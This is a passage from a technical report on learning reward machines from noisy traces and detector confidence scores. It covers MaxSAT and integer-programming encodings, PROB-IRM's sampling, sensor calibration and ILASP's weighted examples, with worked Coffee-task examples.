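*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same loss, the share of misclassified traces, and also defines the task as finding a minimal formula whose loss is strictly below a threshold κ. Setting κ = 0 would therefore rule out every formula, including a perfect one.

Other recent learners address different problems. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) targets formulas of size greater than 15, which are far larger than those in the MaxSAT benchmark and which the earlier tool Scarlet can't learn reliably. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the learner chooses questions for a teacher, who labels traces and answers questions in natural language. It identified every target formula in its benchmark with few queries, but the paper lists noisy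 labels as future work. A wrong answer could do more damage in this setting than a wrong label in a fixed sample, since each answer helps determine which formulas remain possible.

### The same problem as an integer program

Integer programming minimises a linear cost subject to linear inequalities over whole-number variables. *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization* (Shvo et al., 2021) uses this kind of method to learn automata that classify sequences.

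The machine encoding above translates directly into an integer program if true becomes 1 and false becomes 0. For each p and ℓ, the values d(p, ℓ, q) must add up to 1 over all q. The rule for reading a label becomes x(λℓ, q) ≥ x(λ, p) + d(p, ℓ, q) − 1, which has an effect only when x(λ, p) and d(p, ℓ, q) are both 1. Each trace gets an error variable e. The constraint is x(λ, accepting) ≥ 1 − e for a goal trace and x(λ, accepting) ≤ e for an incomplete trace. The program minimises the weighted sum of the error variables.

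The same sum can include a size penalty λ̂ · z(q) for each state q, where z(q) is 1 if the machine uses q, subject to d(p, ℓ, q) ≤ z(q), and λ̂ is the penalty per state in units of trace weight. The solver then minimises the penalised objective in one run, up to a maximum number of states. MaxSAT can do the same with a soft clause "not z(q)" for each state, so the choice between the two formulations is mainly a choice of solver.

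Integer-programming solvers usually start by allowing fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the cost. For this encoding, that bound can be useless. Suppose that, on the ten Coffee traces, every label leads half to u₀ and half to u₁ from both of those states. After two steps, the right-hand side of the reading rule is at most 0, so the solver can place each longer trace wherever its outcome requires. All ten traces then fit at zero cost, although the best real three-state machine has one error. To prove that this error is unavoidable, the solver has to fix variables to 0 or 1 and search.

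### Would this work for reward machines?

*What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of learners for temporal formulas, suggests that almost all constraint-based methods could handle noise in this way if their solver allows soft constraints. A brief search of preprints found no MaxSAT learner for reward machines themselves, though one may exist elsewhere. PROB-IRM, the closest in purpose, uses ILASP instead.

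Recent SAT-based learners of reward machines still treat their constraints as hard. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) learns from an optimal agent's behaviour without seeing its rewards. If the agent acts differently in the same square after two label sequences, those sequences must lead to different machine states. A patrol task on a grid of 16 squares produced 7,264 such pairs after a reduction similar to trace compression, and 168,341 without it. The pairs are reliable because Shehab and colleagues assume that they know the agent's action probabilities exactly. With finitely many demonstrations, the observed frequencies would differ by chance for almost any two sequences, so many pairs would be false. They leave that case to future work. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) uses the same kind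 of pair in a SAT problem that also infers the labelling function.

*Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tolerates errors in the automaton a language model suggests for the task, rather than errors in the traces. The learner drops the suggestion if a rewarded trace contradicts it. This protects the agent from bad suggestions as long as the traces are right, but if the detector misses the coffee in a successful run, the same rule discards a correct suggestion.

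Softening the constraints on rewards would make JIRP tolerant of noise. In the encoding that Corazza and colleagues describe, three groups of constraints set the initial state, give each state one successor per label, and make each trace follow the transitions, all without involving rewards. The fourth group requires the machine's output on reading label ℓ in state p to match the reward the agent received. JIRP requires an exact match. Corazza and colleagues allow a difference of up to a known bound, which handles fluctuating rewards but not a missed coffee, where the reward differs by the full amount.

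The learner should count whole traces instead of simply making each of these reward constraints soft. A goal trace with 100 steps has 99 rewards of 0 and one of 1, so a machine that always outputs 0 matches 99% of them and would pass with κ = 0.01. To count whole traces, the learner can add one new variable f for each trace, a hard clause for every step requiring the output to match the reward if f is true, and a soft clause "f" with the weight of the trace.

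JIRP would also have to collect traces differently, because it stores only those that contradict its current machine. Suppose it stores ten correct traces before it finds the true machine, and 5% of the next 1,000 episodes produce traces that conflict with that machine. If it keeps the machine and continues to store counterexamples, it will have 60 traces, and the true machine will misclassify 50 of them, a loss of 83% at a noise rate of 5%. κ is meaningful only if the learner stores every trace or a random sample of them.

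## How can detector confidence scores replace hard labels?

The MaxSAT learners treat each label as a list of true propositions, and when a trace doesn't fit, they discard the whole trace. Many detectors provide more information. A neural network that looks for coffee in a camera image outputs a score between 0 and 1, and even a simple on/off sensor has a measurable error rate. A learner can use these figures to estimate each event's probability and keep that instead of a yes or no.

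PROB-IRM uses a noisy labelling function, which takes one step of an episode (the state, the action and the next state) and returns a probability for every proposition instead of the set of true ones. Its outputs over an episode form a noisy trace, in which one entry might be {coffee: 0.65, office: 0.0001}. PROB-IRM treats the episode's outcome as certain, without attaching a probability to it.

### A 99% accurate sensor that is right 65% of the time

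Parac and colleagues accept any model that supplies such probabilities. In their main experiments, the sensors are binary, and two numbers describe each one. Its sensitivity s is the probability that it fires when the event is present, and its specificity c is the probability that it stays silent when the event is absent. The agent also needs a prior p, the probability of the event before any reading, which they estimate from how often the event occurs in the environment. Bayes' rule then gives

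P(event | sensor fired) = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p)).

In one worked example, two of OfficeWorld's 108 squares have coffee, and the coffee sensor has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99. When the sensor fires, the probability that the agent is on a coffee square is only 0.65.

Suppose the agent takes 10,800 steps, spread evenly over the grid. It spends 200 of them on a coffee square, where the sensor fires 198 times, and 10,600 elsewhere, where the sensor fires by mistake 106 times. Of the 304 firings, 65% are correct. The sensor seldom makes a mistake, but coffee is so rare that mistakes make up about a third of its firings. The office occupies just one square, so an equally accurate office sensor is right only 48% of the time it fires. A silent coffee sensor is much more informative, because the probability of coffee after a silent reading is about 0.0002.

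Nearly all the errors are therefore false alarms. In the 10,800 steps, the coffee sensor reports coffee 106 times when there is none and misses it twice. Missed events, which mainly spoil goal traces, are rare with sensors like these. A more common fault is a false coffee report followed by a visit to the office, which makes an incomplete trace conflict with the true machine.

### What a sensor confidence of 0.8 means

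The PROB-IRM experiments run this calculation backwards. The experimenters choose the probability that an event really happened given that its sensor fired, called sensor confidence here, and set the sensitivity and specificity to whatever common value a produces it. With a prior of 2 in 108, the odds against coffee are 53 to 1, and a sensor confidence of q requires

a / (1 − a) = 53 · q / (1 − q).

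For q = 0.8 the right-hand side is 212, so a is 212/213. The last column below is the chance that a 100-step episode contains at least one false coffee report if the agent never touches a coffee square.

| Sensor confidence | Sensitivity and specificity | Wrong readings | Episodes with a false coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.1% | 1 in 54 | 85% |
| 0.65 | 99.0% | 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 1 in 213 | 38% |
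| 0.9 | 99.8% | 1 in 478 | 19% |

A sensor confidence of 0.8 therefore means that one coffee report in five is wrong, not one label in five, and the sensor reports coffee on only about one step in 43. The noise is still substantial at the level of whole traces, as the last column shows.

The two PROB-IRM papers use "sensor confidence" to mean different things, which makes their figures easy to misread. Parać and colleagues (2024) use it for a sensor's sensitivity and specificity, although they state that 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 are posterior probabilities. The 2026 paper uses it for the posterior, but also calls the same figure sensor accuracy and describes 0.8 as a 20% error rate. Taken literally, that description implies that PROB-IRM copes with sensors that get a fifth of their readings wrong. A coffee sensor with that error rate would be right only 7% of the time it fired, and neither paper's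 main experiments include anything close to that.

### Three ways to turn scores into training data

ILASP, like the MaxSAT learners, needs true-or-false traces, so noisy traces have to be converted first. For example, in the successful Coffee run from the beginning of this report, the agent fetches coffee at the second step and reaches the office at the fifth. If both sensors are 99% accurate and both fire when they should, the noisy trace is ⟨{}, {coffee: 0.65}, {}, {}, {office: 0.48}⟩, with outcome goal. This leaves out probabilities below 0.001.

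**Thresholding** treats every proposition with a confidence score above a chosen cut-off as true. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps the coffee but drops the office, so the learner receives ⟨{coffee}⟩ as a goal trace, the same faulty record that a missed office produces. The conversion caused this error, since the sensors made no mistake. A cut-off of 0.4 would have given the correct trace.

**Weighting with a t-norm** keeps one version of the trace but adjusts how much it counts. A t-norm is a function that extends "and" from true and false to numbers between 0 and 1. The order and grouping of its inputs don't matter, its output never falls when an input rises, and combining a number with 1 leaves the number unchanged. Multiplication and the minimum are both t-norms. *FFNSL* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2021) uses the minimum to connect neural networks to ILASP and to a related learner called FastLAS.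 The system takes the network's most likely answer for each input and weights the whole example by the lowest confidence among those answers. In one task, the learner must infer the rules of a card game from photographs of four cards and the name of the winner. If the network recognises the cards with confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.94, the example's weight is 0.80. ILASP needs a positive whole number as the penalty, so the system multiplies the weight by 100, rounds down and adds 1, which gives 81.

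For the Coffee run, the most likely reading is "coffee" at the second step (0.65) and "no office" at the fifth (0.52). The learner again receives ⟨{coffee}⟩ as a goal trace, now with a penalty of 52.

**Sampling** is PROB-IRM's method. At every step, it makes a Bernoulli draw for each proposition, using the proposition's probability, to set it to true or false. This produces a grounded trace, which PROB-IRM compresses as usual. It repeats the process ten times for each noisy trace and counts identical copies together. For the Coffee run, the average result over ten sampled traces is as follows.

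| Grounded trace | Probability | Expected copies in ten | Outcome by the correct machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.34 | 3.4 | incomplete |
| coffee, office | 0.31 | 3.1 | goal |
| empty | 0.18 | 1.8 | incomplete |
| office | 0.17 | 1.7 | incomplete |

The correct trace appears in the sample nearly as often as the most common one. Only about one in forty sets of ten draws would not contain it.

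Parać and colleagues reject a single t-norm weight because an example built that way can represent only the most likely trace, which they found too restrictive. In the Coffee run, the true sequence has a probability of 0.31 and the wrong one 0.34, so the t-norm method discards the true sequence. Neither PROB-IRM paper reports an experiment that compares the two methods.

There are two more reasons to doubt that the minimum suits traces of events. First, the most likely answer to a yes-or-no question always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so the penalty can only range from 51 to 101. A trace that depends on a 50-50 guess still counts about half as much as a certain one, whereas the log-odds rule would give it no weight. Second, the minimum ignores length. Cunnington and colleagues also test their system on Sudoku grids, where it reads up to 81 handwritten digits. If it recognised every digit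 with a confidence of 0.9, the penalty would be 91, but the chance that all 81 digits were right would be about 1 in 5,000 if the errors were independent. Multiplying the confidences would avoid this but would leave long traces with almost no weight. On the tasks they chose, Cunnington and colleagues report that their system's rules were more accurate than those that random forests and deep networks learned from the same classifiers, even when the images differed from the classifiers' training images.

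Sampling can make a wrong machine score better than the true one on a noisy trace. Over many draws, the share of the trace's weight that a machine loses approaches the probability that it misclassifies a grounded version of the trace. In the Coffee run, the true machine loses 69% of the weight, although nothing went wrong in the episode. A wrong machine that gives reward for either coffee or the office loses only 18%. To favor the true machine, the learner needs incomplete traces, such as those in which the agent fetched coffee but never reached the office. Sampling also doesn't use the outcome to work out which events happened. Inferring from the success that both events happened requires knowing the task, which the learner is still trying to find.

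### When a cut-off works fully or fails fully

Parać and colleagues tested thresholding on the Coffee task with all three relevant sensors (coffee, office and decoration) noisy, each at a sensor confidence of 0.8. PROB-IRM agents trained with a cut-off of 0.7 learned the task well, while those trained with a cut-off of 0.9 learned nothing. Parać and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with a different algorithm for training the policy and got the same pattern.

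The result follows from the sensor model. A binary sensor produces only two probabilities, here 0.8 after it fires and almost 0 after it stays silent. Any cut-off between the two reproduces the sensor's raw reports, and any cut-off above 0.8 makes every proposition false at every step, which leaves only empty traces. All three sensors pass or fail together only because they have the same confidence. In the Coffee run above, where they had the same accuracy instead, a cut-off of 0.5 removed the office reports and kept the coffee reports. The experiment also confirms that 0.8 is a posterior. If it had been the sensitivity and specificity, a coffee report would have had a probability of 7%, and the cut-off of 0.7 would have failed too.

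The 2024 paper attributes the success at 0.7 to the cut-off identifying the truth value of every proposition correctly. That can't be quite right, since one report in five is still false. At 0.7, PROB-IRM received the sensors' reports with all their false alarms and still learned the task from those hard labels, presumably because it can leave some examples unexplained. ISA, which must fit every trace, also works from raw sensor reports, and its performance on Coffee fell substantially when the coffee sensor alone was noisy. For binary sensors, tolerating some wrong traces may matter more than keeping the probabilities. The comparison is indirect, because the two results come from different noise settings and the two learners differ in other ways.

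Parać and colleagues object on practical grounds that a designer must know the posterior or tune the cut-off. This is fair, but a designer who can compute the probabilities that PROB-IRM needs already knows where to set the cut-off.

Detectors that give many different scores are a harder case. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that know the reward machine but can't observe its propositions reliably. In its simplest environment, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't tell gold from iron pyrite and has only a map with the probability of gold in each cell. A cut-off of 0.5 gives the right answer everywhere except in one cell, which contains pyrite but has a score of 0.6. Agents trained with this cut-off often dig in that nearby cell and go straight to the depot without gold.

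### Are the readings independent?

PROB-IRM assumes that the probability of each proposition depends only on its own sensor's reading at that step, and it makes a separate draw for each. Suppose a camera detects an object that is certainly either coffee or mail and gives each a probability of 0.5. Independent draws record both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter, so half of the grounded labels for that step are impossible. Li and colleagues' version of belief updating avoids this problem because its detector gives a probability to each possible set of propositions. With OfficeWorld's eight propositions, that means 256 probabilities at every step.

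A more serious problem arises when the robot treats repeated scores for the same cell as independent evidence. In the gold example, digging once in a cell with a score of 0.3 gives the robot a 0.3 chance of having gold. If it digs there again, its estimate rises to 0.51, and after k digs it is 1 − 0.7^k, or 97% after ten. The cell either contains gold or doesn't, so the true chance stays at 0.3. Agents trained on these inflated estimates dig in the same cell repeatedly.

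Li and colleagues found the same failure in a household task. A cleaning robot starts in the foyer and must make sure three chores in the kitchen are done before it leaves. Any of the chores may already be done, but the robot can't see the kitchen from the foyer, so at each step its detector gives every chore a small probability of being done. The robot often stayed in the foyer until these small probabilities had accumulated into a high probability for all three chores.

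PROB-IRM's draws accumulate in the same way. Parac and colleagues describe an agent that stays on a coffee square while the 99% accurate sensor fires three times. The probability that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. These figures describe the agent's belief about the machine state while it acts, but the grounded traces have the same problem, because 96% of them in this example contain at least one coffee.

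The correct figure depends on why the sensor makes mistakes. Repeated readings of a square add no information if the errors come from something fixed there, such as a coffee-coloured bin, but they add more than PROB-IRM allows for if the errors are independent from one reading to the next.

| Readings on one square | PROB-IRM | Correct if errors belong to the square | Correct if errors are fresh each time |
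|---|---|---|---|
| fires once | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| fires twice | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.995 |
| fires three times | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.9999 |
| fires, then stays silent | 0.65 | cannot happen | 0.02 |

PROB-IRM's figures would be correct if coffee appeared and vanished at random from one step to the next. On a fixed map, they are wrong under both kinds of error. The gap is largest in the last row, where a silent reading after a firing should cancel it and return the probability to the prior of 2%. PROB-IRM's rule can't lower the probability once a firing has raised it.

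Parac and colleagues acknowledge the overestimate and say that it had minimal practical impact in their experiments. However, their main experiments use sensors defined only by sensitivity and specificity, whose errors are independent from one reading to the next, so they don't test a detector that keeps making the same mistake. A smaller experiment comes closer to this case by replacing the sensors with linear classifiers trained on observations from 1,000 random episodes. A fixed classifier gives the same answer whenever it gets the same observation, so its errors repeat. With these classifiers, agents given a perfect, handcrafted machine did not reach full performance on Coffee, and PROB-IRM agents did slightly worse. Repeated errors may be part of the reason, but some of the classifiers were also poor.

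One remedy is to count only the first reading on each square. Li and colleagues use this in the gold environment, where it leads the agent to dig in several different cells, improving its odds. This method needs a small, fixed set of squares, so it doesn't carry over to camera images in which no two views are identical. For environments with such images, they train a neural network to predict the reward machine's current state directly from the whole history. It was the most accurate of their methods in every environment, but its training data must include the true machine states, which a learner still trying to find the machine doesn't have.

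### Scores from trained detectors

All of these calculations assume that the detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match the observed frequencies. For example, among all readings with a score of 0.8, the event should have happened in 80%. Bayes' rule gives calibrated probabilities if the sensitivity, specificity and prior are correct, but a neural network's scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated.

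Most classifiers produce their scores with a softmax layer, which raises e to the power of each class's raw score and divides by the total. Cunnington and colleagues list three weaknesses of this method. First, the exponential inflates confidence, so if one of two classes leads by 5 in raw score, it receives 99.3%. Second, the scores only compare the known classes with each other, so a network trained on standard playing cards must still choose one of the 52 when given an image of something else. Third, the usual training objective rewards correct predictions but not accurate estimates of uncertainty. They therefore also test a network that replaces softmax with an estimate of how uncertain the class probabilities are, and that trains on artificially generated unfamiliar images.

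Miscalibration affects the three conversion methods differently. Suppose a detector gives every coffee it reports a score of 0.99 but is right only 80% of the time. A cut-off of 0.7 gives the same result as it would with a calibrated score of 0.8, because both scores are above it. The t-norm penalty is 100 instead of 81. Sampling is affected most, because each false coffee appears in 99% of the grounded traces instead of 80%. PROB-IRM's advantage over thresholding therefore depends on checking that the detector's scores are calibrated.

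Published checks on learned detectors mostly don't measure whether their confidence scores are accurate. For their linear classifiers, Parac and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of reports that are right with the share of events detected. Averaged over ten runs, these range from 0.95 for mail and 0.94 for coffee to 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. F1 depends only on yes-or-no decisions, so a detector with a high F1 score can still be badly overconfident.

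Li and colleagues trained their detectors on 2,000 episodes per environment, collected by an agent acting at random and labelled with the true propositions. They measured precision and recall and found that the most important events, such as running a red light in a driving task, were uncertain. In that task they also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as a detector without task-specific training, giving it rendered images and written descriptions of the propositions. It did nearly as well as the trained detector. Their score was the log-probability assigned to the true state of the reward machine over 100 test episodes. This score penalises confident mistakes, but it combines the detector's errors with those of the method that tracks the state. Newer vision-language models are probably more accurate on such images, but that alone would not make their confidence scores calibrated.

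A standard correction is to run the detector on episodes with known labels, group its readings by score, and replace each score with the share of readings in its group that were right. This takes a lot of data when the event is rare. With a prior of 2 in 108, a sample of 1,000 steps contains only about 19 coffees.

The correction also goes out of date as the agent learns. At first the agent wanders and is seldom on a coffee square, but suppose that after training it takes short routes and spends one step in ten there. The same 99% accurate sensor is then right 92% of the times it fires, up from 65%. Parac and colleagues don't update their sensor model as new information arrives. If the prior still came from counting squares, sampling would leave the coffee out of 35% of the grounded traces in which it should appear, compared with 8% if the prior were updated. For a binary sensor, the learner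 only has to estimate the prior again from recent episodes and recompute the posterior, because the sensor's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on where the agent goes. Li and colleagues handled the same shift in two of their environments by continuing to train the detectors on data from the improving agent, which requires true labels throughout training.

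## How does weighted inductive logic programming learn a reward machine?

PROB-IRM's sampling step produces a collection of grounded traces, many of them identical, and ILASP then looks for a reward machine that explains them. ILASP is a system for inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that learns logic programs. The user supplies the rules that already hold in the problem and a set of candidate rules, and the learner picks the subset of candidates that best fits the examples.

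### Programs and answer sets

ILASP learns programs in answer set programming, a language for describing a problem as rules and letting a solver find the solutions. This program has two rules:

```
paid :- delivered, not broken.
delivered.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if". The first rule makes "paid" true if "delivered" is true and "broken" cannot be derived from the program. The second rule has no conditions, so it is a fact.

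A solution is called an answer set. To test a guessed set of atoms, such as {delivered, paid}, we delete every rule that contains "not x" for some x in the guess, then remove the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. The guess is an answer set if it equals the smallest set that satisfies the rules that are left. Here "broken" is not in the guess, so the first rule becomes "paid if delivered", and the smallest set that satisfies both rules is {delivered, paid}. Adding the fact "broken." changes the only answer set to {delivered, broken}, so a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion.

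A rule with nothing before the ":-" is a constraint. For example, ":- broken." eliminates every answer set that contains "broken". Constraints can leave a program with no answer set.

### What an ILASP task contains

Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, extended ILASP to examples that may be wrong. PROB-IRM uses this version of the task, which has three components:

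- the background knowledge B, a program that always applies;
- the hypothesis space, a list of rules that the learned program H may contain;
- the examples, each with a penalty, a set of inclusions, a set of exclusions and a context, which is a small program that holds only for that example.

H covers an example if B, H and the context together have an answer set that contains every inclusion and no exclusion. The score of H is its length, usually the number of literals, plus the penalties of the examples it fails to cover. ILASP returns a program with the lowest score. Each penalty is a positive whole number or infinity. A program that fails to cover an example with an infinite penalty has an infinite score and does not count as a solution, so one task can combine examples that must be covered with examples that may be noise.

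Parac and colleagues illustrate the effect of finite penalties with a small task. The background knowledge is "b :- c." The first example has the context "c." and requires a. The second has an empty context and forbids a. The intended rule is therefore "a :- b." These are the scores of some candidate programs.

| Program | Length | Examples missed | Score, infinite penalties | Score, penalties of 1 | Score, penalties of 3 |
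|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | first | ∞ | 1 | 3 |
| a. | 1 | second | ∞ | 2 | 4 |
| a :- b. | 2 | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a :- not b. | 2 | both | ∞ | 4 | 8 |

With infinite penalties, only the intended rule has a finite score. If each penalty is 1, the empty program has the lowest score, because missing one example adds 1 to the score while a rule of length 2 adds 2. The intended rule has the lowest score again once each penalty exceeds 2.

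Raising the penalties unevenly causes a different problem, because a learner that gives too much weight to one kind of example can ignore the others. For instance, if only the first example's penalty rises to 3, the fact "a." scores 2 and ties with the intended rule, although it makes a true everywhere.

### Writing a machine as a logic program

PROB-IRM adapts an encoding that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues designed for ISA. The learned program H lists the machine's edges and the conditions on them. For the edge from u₀ to u₁ in the Coffee machine, which needs coffee and no office, H contains three rules, given here with plainer names than in the original:

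```
edge(u0, u1).
blocked(u0, u1, T) :- not prop(coffee, T), step(T).
blocked(u0, u1, T) :- prop(office, T), step(T).
```

The atom prop(coffee, T) means that the label at step T contains coffee. The rules describe when the edge is blocked instead of when it is open. Parac and colleagues say that this form shrinks the search space and speeds up learning.

In the direct form, a rule for an open edge would have to list the whole condition in its body. Each of OfficeWorld's eight propositions can be required true, required false or left out, so each edge has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible conditions. In the negated form, each requirement is a separate rule, and there are only 16 per edge. If PROB-IRM's ten states include the accepting and rejecting ones, there are 72 possible edges. The hypothesis space then has 72 × 17 = 1,224 rules, compared with over 470,000 for the direct form. The size matters because,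 as Law and colleagues explain, every version of ILASP up to theirs begins by listing the whole hypothesis space.

The requirements on one edge are joined by "and", so a condition such as "A or B" needs two edges between the same pair of states. The PROB-IRM experiments allow only one edge per pair.

The background knowledge explains how any machine reads a trace:

```
st(0, u0).
st(T+1, Y) :- st(T, X), move(X, Y, T).
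accept :- last(T), st(T+1, acc).
reject :- last(T), st(T+1, rej).

open(X, Y, T) :- edge(X, Y), not blocked(X, Y, T), step(T).
leaves(X, T) :- open(X, Y, T).
move(X, Y, T) :- open(X, Y, T).
move(X, X, T) :- used(X), not leaves(X, T), step(T).
```

The first block starts the machine in u₀, moves it one state per label, and derives "accept" or "reject" if the machine is in the corresponding state after the last label. The second block opens an edge unless something prevents it, and keeps the machine in its current state if no edge is open. Further constraints make the machine deterministic.

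Without more constraints, ILASP would also waste time on copies of the same machine with different state names. Suppose the initial, accepting and rejecting states have fixed names, and seven other names are interchangeable. The VisitABCD task, in which the agent must visit A, B, C and D in order, needs three intermediate states, so there are 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ways to name them. *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the first paper on ISA, numbers the states and requires the machine to visit them in increasing order. For VisitABCD, this leaves 35 ways, one for each choice of three names from the seven. Parac and colleagues also require the machine to use the lowest numbers available, which leaves only one way.

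### One Coffee trace as an ILASP example

Each outcome becomes a requirement on the atoms "accept" and "reject".

| Outcome | Inclusions | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| goal | accept | reject |
| dead-end | reject | accept |
| incomplete | none | accept, reject |

The successful Coffee run, compressed to ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩, gives this example:

```
penalty:     1 (before adjustment)
inclusions:  accept
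exclusions:  reject
context:     prop(coffee, 0).  prop(office, 1).
             step(0).  step(1).  last(1).
             :- last(T), st(S, acc), S <= T.
```

At step 0 the label contains coffee but not office, so nothing blocks the edge from u₀ to u₁. The edge from u₀ to the accepting state is blocked because there is no office, and the edge to the rejecting state is blocked because there is no decoration. The machine therefore moves to u₁. At step 1 the label contains office, so the machine moves to the accepting state. This is the last step, so the program derives "accept", and the Coffee machine covers the example.

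The constraint at the end of the context forbids the machine from reaching the accepting state before the last label. Parac and colleagues include it to speed up learning, but it also makes the test stricter. A machine that gives reward for coffee alone would end this trace in the accepting state, because it can't leave that state after reaching it. The constraint rejects this machine because the episode continued after the coffee.

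PROB-IRM adds a similar check by turning the beginnings of goal and dead-end traces into incomplete examples. The run above also yields ⟨{coffee}⟩ as an incomplete example, which gives the learner evidence that coffee alone doesn't finish the task.

Both checks increase the damage from a false alarm. Suppose the agent fetches coffee, the office sensor fires by mistake, and the agent then passes A and makes the delivery. A grounded trace that keeps the false report is ⟨{coffee}, {office}, {A}, {office}⟩, with outcome goal. The true machine accepts at the second label, so it breaks the constraint and fails the example. It also fails two of the incomplete examples made from the same trace, ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ and ⟨{coffee}, {office}, {A}⟩. The first of these contradicts every correct delivery.

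### The penalty of each example

Parać and colleagues gave every sampled trace a penalty of 1, then rebalanced the outcomes and merged identical copies. The 2026 version states the rule as a formula. For an example whose outcome is c, the penalty is proportional to

(1/n_c) · (k + w · k′),

and PROB-IRM scales the results so that all the penalties add up to a fixed budget.

The class weight is 1/n_c, where n_c is the number of examples with outcome c. Without it, the most common outcome would dominate the score. Law and colleagues had the same problem with video data of people meeting and parting, where only 22 of 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments showed a change in who was meeting. They gave each of those 22 a penalty of 100, because with equal penalties ILASP would probably have treated them all as noise and returned the empty program.

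**The duplicate count k** is the number of identical grounded traces. A single example with its penalty multiplied by k replaces all the copies. This doesn't change the optimum, because a program that failed to cover k copies would incur the penalty k times. Sampling gives a likely version of an episode more copies than an unlikely one. The detector's probabilities affect ILASP's input only through this count.

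PROB-IRM also generates traces from the machine it is replacing, to preserve behaviour that the agent no longer demonstrates. Here k′ counts these generated traces, and w is the weight of each one relative to a trace from experience. The experiments use w = 0.25, so four traces from the old machine count as much as one from experience. Setting w to 0 removes them.

To simplify the learning task, PROB-IRM discards any example whose penalty is below 2.

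Parac and colleagues tested the class weights on the Coffee task by comparing them with equal weights for all examples. With equal weights, the first reward machine captured only that the agent should avoid decorations. An agent that moves at random breaks a decoration more often than it completes a delivery, so dead-end examples outnumbered goal examples. The agent's traces became more informative once it learned to avoid decorations, but learning was still faster and more stable with the class weights.

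Suppose a first batch of 400 episodes contains one delivery, 99 broken decorations and 300 timeouts. Ten draws from each episode give 4,000 grounded traces. For simplicity, this leaves out the examples made from the beginnings of traces. The budget is 3,200, and the length counts 2 for each edge and 1 for each condition, the values Parac and colleagues use to test the balance between fit and simplicity.

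| | Equal weights | Class weights |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per goal copy | 0.8 | 107 |
| Penalty per dead-end copy | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Penalty per incomplete copy | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Cost of missing all ten goal copies | 8 | 1,067 |

Lower scores are better. A machine with one edge, from u₀ to the rejecting state on a decoration, has length 3. With equal weights, it scores at most 11 if it misses only the goal traces. A machine for the whole task needs at least four edges and six conditions, so its length alone adds at least 14 to its score. With class weights, the short machine scores about 1,070, which is much worse than the full machine's score.

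The class weights also change which traces PROB-IRM discards. With equal weights, an example needs three identical copies to reach the minimum penalty of 2. With class weights, an incomplete example needs six copies, a dead-end example two, and a goal example only one. A goal trace that appears once because of a detection error would weigh 107, while an extra edge with one condition adds only 3 to the objective. ILASP would therefore add states and edges to explain the trace unless other traces contradict it. The problem shrinks as the agent improves, because more goal traces then share the same total weight.

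### Why ISA's search for the smallest machine no longer works

ISA adds a state only when ILASP reports that no machine of the current size covers every example.

When the penalties are finite, ILASP always finds a solution, because even the empty program has a finite score. The empty program corresponds to a reward machine with no edges, which never leaves u₀ and classifies every incomplete trace correctly. A search that began with the initial, accepting and rejecting states would therefore get some machine on its first attempt and stop. For the Coffee task, a machine with only those three states cannot track whether the agent has coffee.

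PROB-IRM runs once with a maximum of ten states. This gives the same best score as searching every size up to ten separately, because the smaller machines are among its candidates. Adding states one at a time until the score stops improving could end the search too early, because one extra state may help very little while two help a lot. Parac and colleagues note that some learners for noise-free traces also fix a maximum in advance.

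The fixed limit makes the hypothesis space the size needed for ten states, even if the task needs four. For the Coffee machine, that means 1,224 candidate rules instead of 102. With this limit, PROB-IRM also loses ISA's guarantee that the machine has as few states as possible. ILASP's score counts rules and does not penalize states directly, so the best-scoring machine may use an extra state if that saves enough edges or conditions.

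### How ILASP copes with wrong examples

Law and colleagues tested ILASP3, the noise-tolerant version of ILASP, on two artificial problems where they could control the share of wrong examples. In the first, ILASP3 had to learn what makes a graph Hamiltonian, meaning that some closed route visits every node exactly once. The researchers generated up to 200 small graphs, mislabelled 5%, 10% or 20% of them, and checked the learned program on 1,000 new graphs. Even at 20% noise, accuracy averaged well over 90% over 50 repetitions, although noisier data took more examples to reach the same accuracy.

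In the second, ILASP3 had to learn a traveller's preferences from pairs of journeys, some of which had the comparison recorded wrongly. Accuracy again averaged over 90% at 20% noise, but fell to just under 80% at 40% noise. With 200 pairs and 20% noise, a run took just over 60 seconds on average.

They also used real data whose contradictions had not been added artificially. In a survey, 60 people compared every pair of ten cars, and some gave inconsistent answers, such as preferring the first car to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No set of preferences can fit such answers, just as no machine can fit two identical traces with different outcomes. ILASP3 predicted held-out comparisons with 0.88 accuracy, against 0.83 for a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier. Many held-out answers followed from the others, so Law and colleagues also ran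 a harder test that left out every comparison involving one car. Accuracy on that test was 0.86.

ILASP can be slow because it always returns a program with the best possible score. On the video data, ILASP3 took 576 seconds on average. OLED, a learner built for this kind of task that doesn't guarantee the best score, took 107 seconds. ILASP3 had the higher F1 score, 0.84 against 0.79.

Noise also makes the search harder. An earlier version, ILASP2i, solved the task for a few examples at a time and added another example whenever the current program missed one. This works well if every example has to hold. But if each example has a penalty of 1 and the program is missing a rule of length 5, ILASP2i has to add six similar examples before their total penalty exceeds the rule's length. ILASP3 instead works out which other examples any program must also miss if it misses a given one, and adds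 their penalties to that example's penalty.

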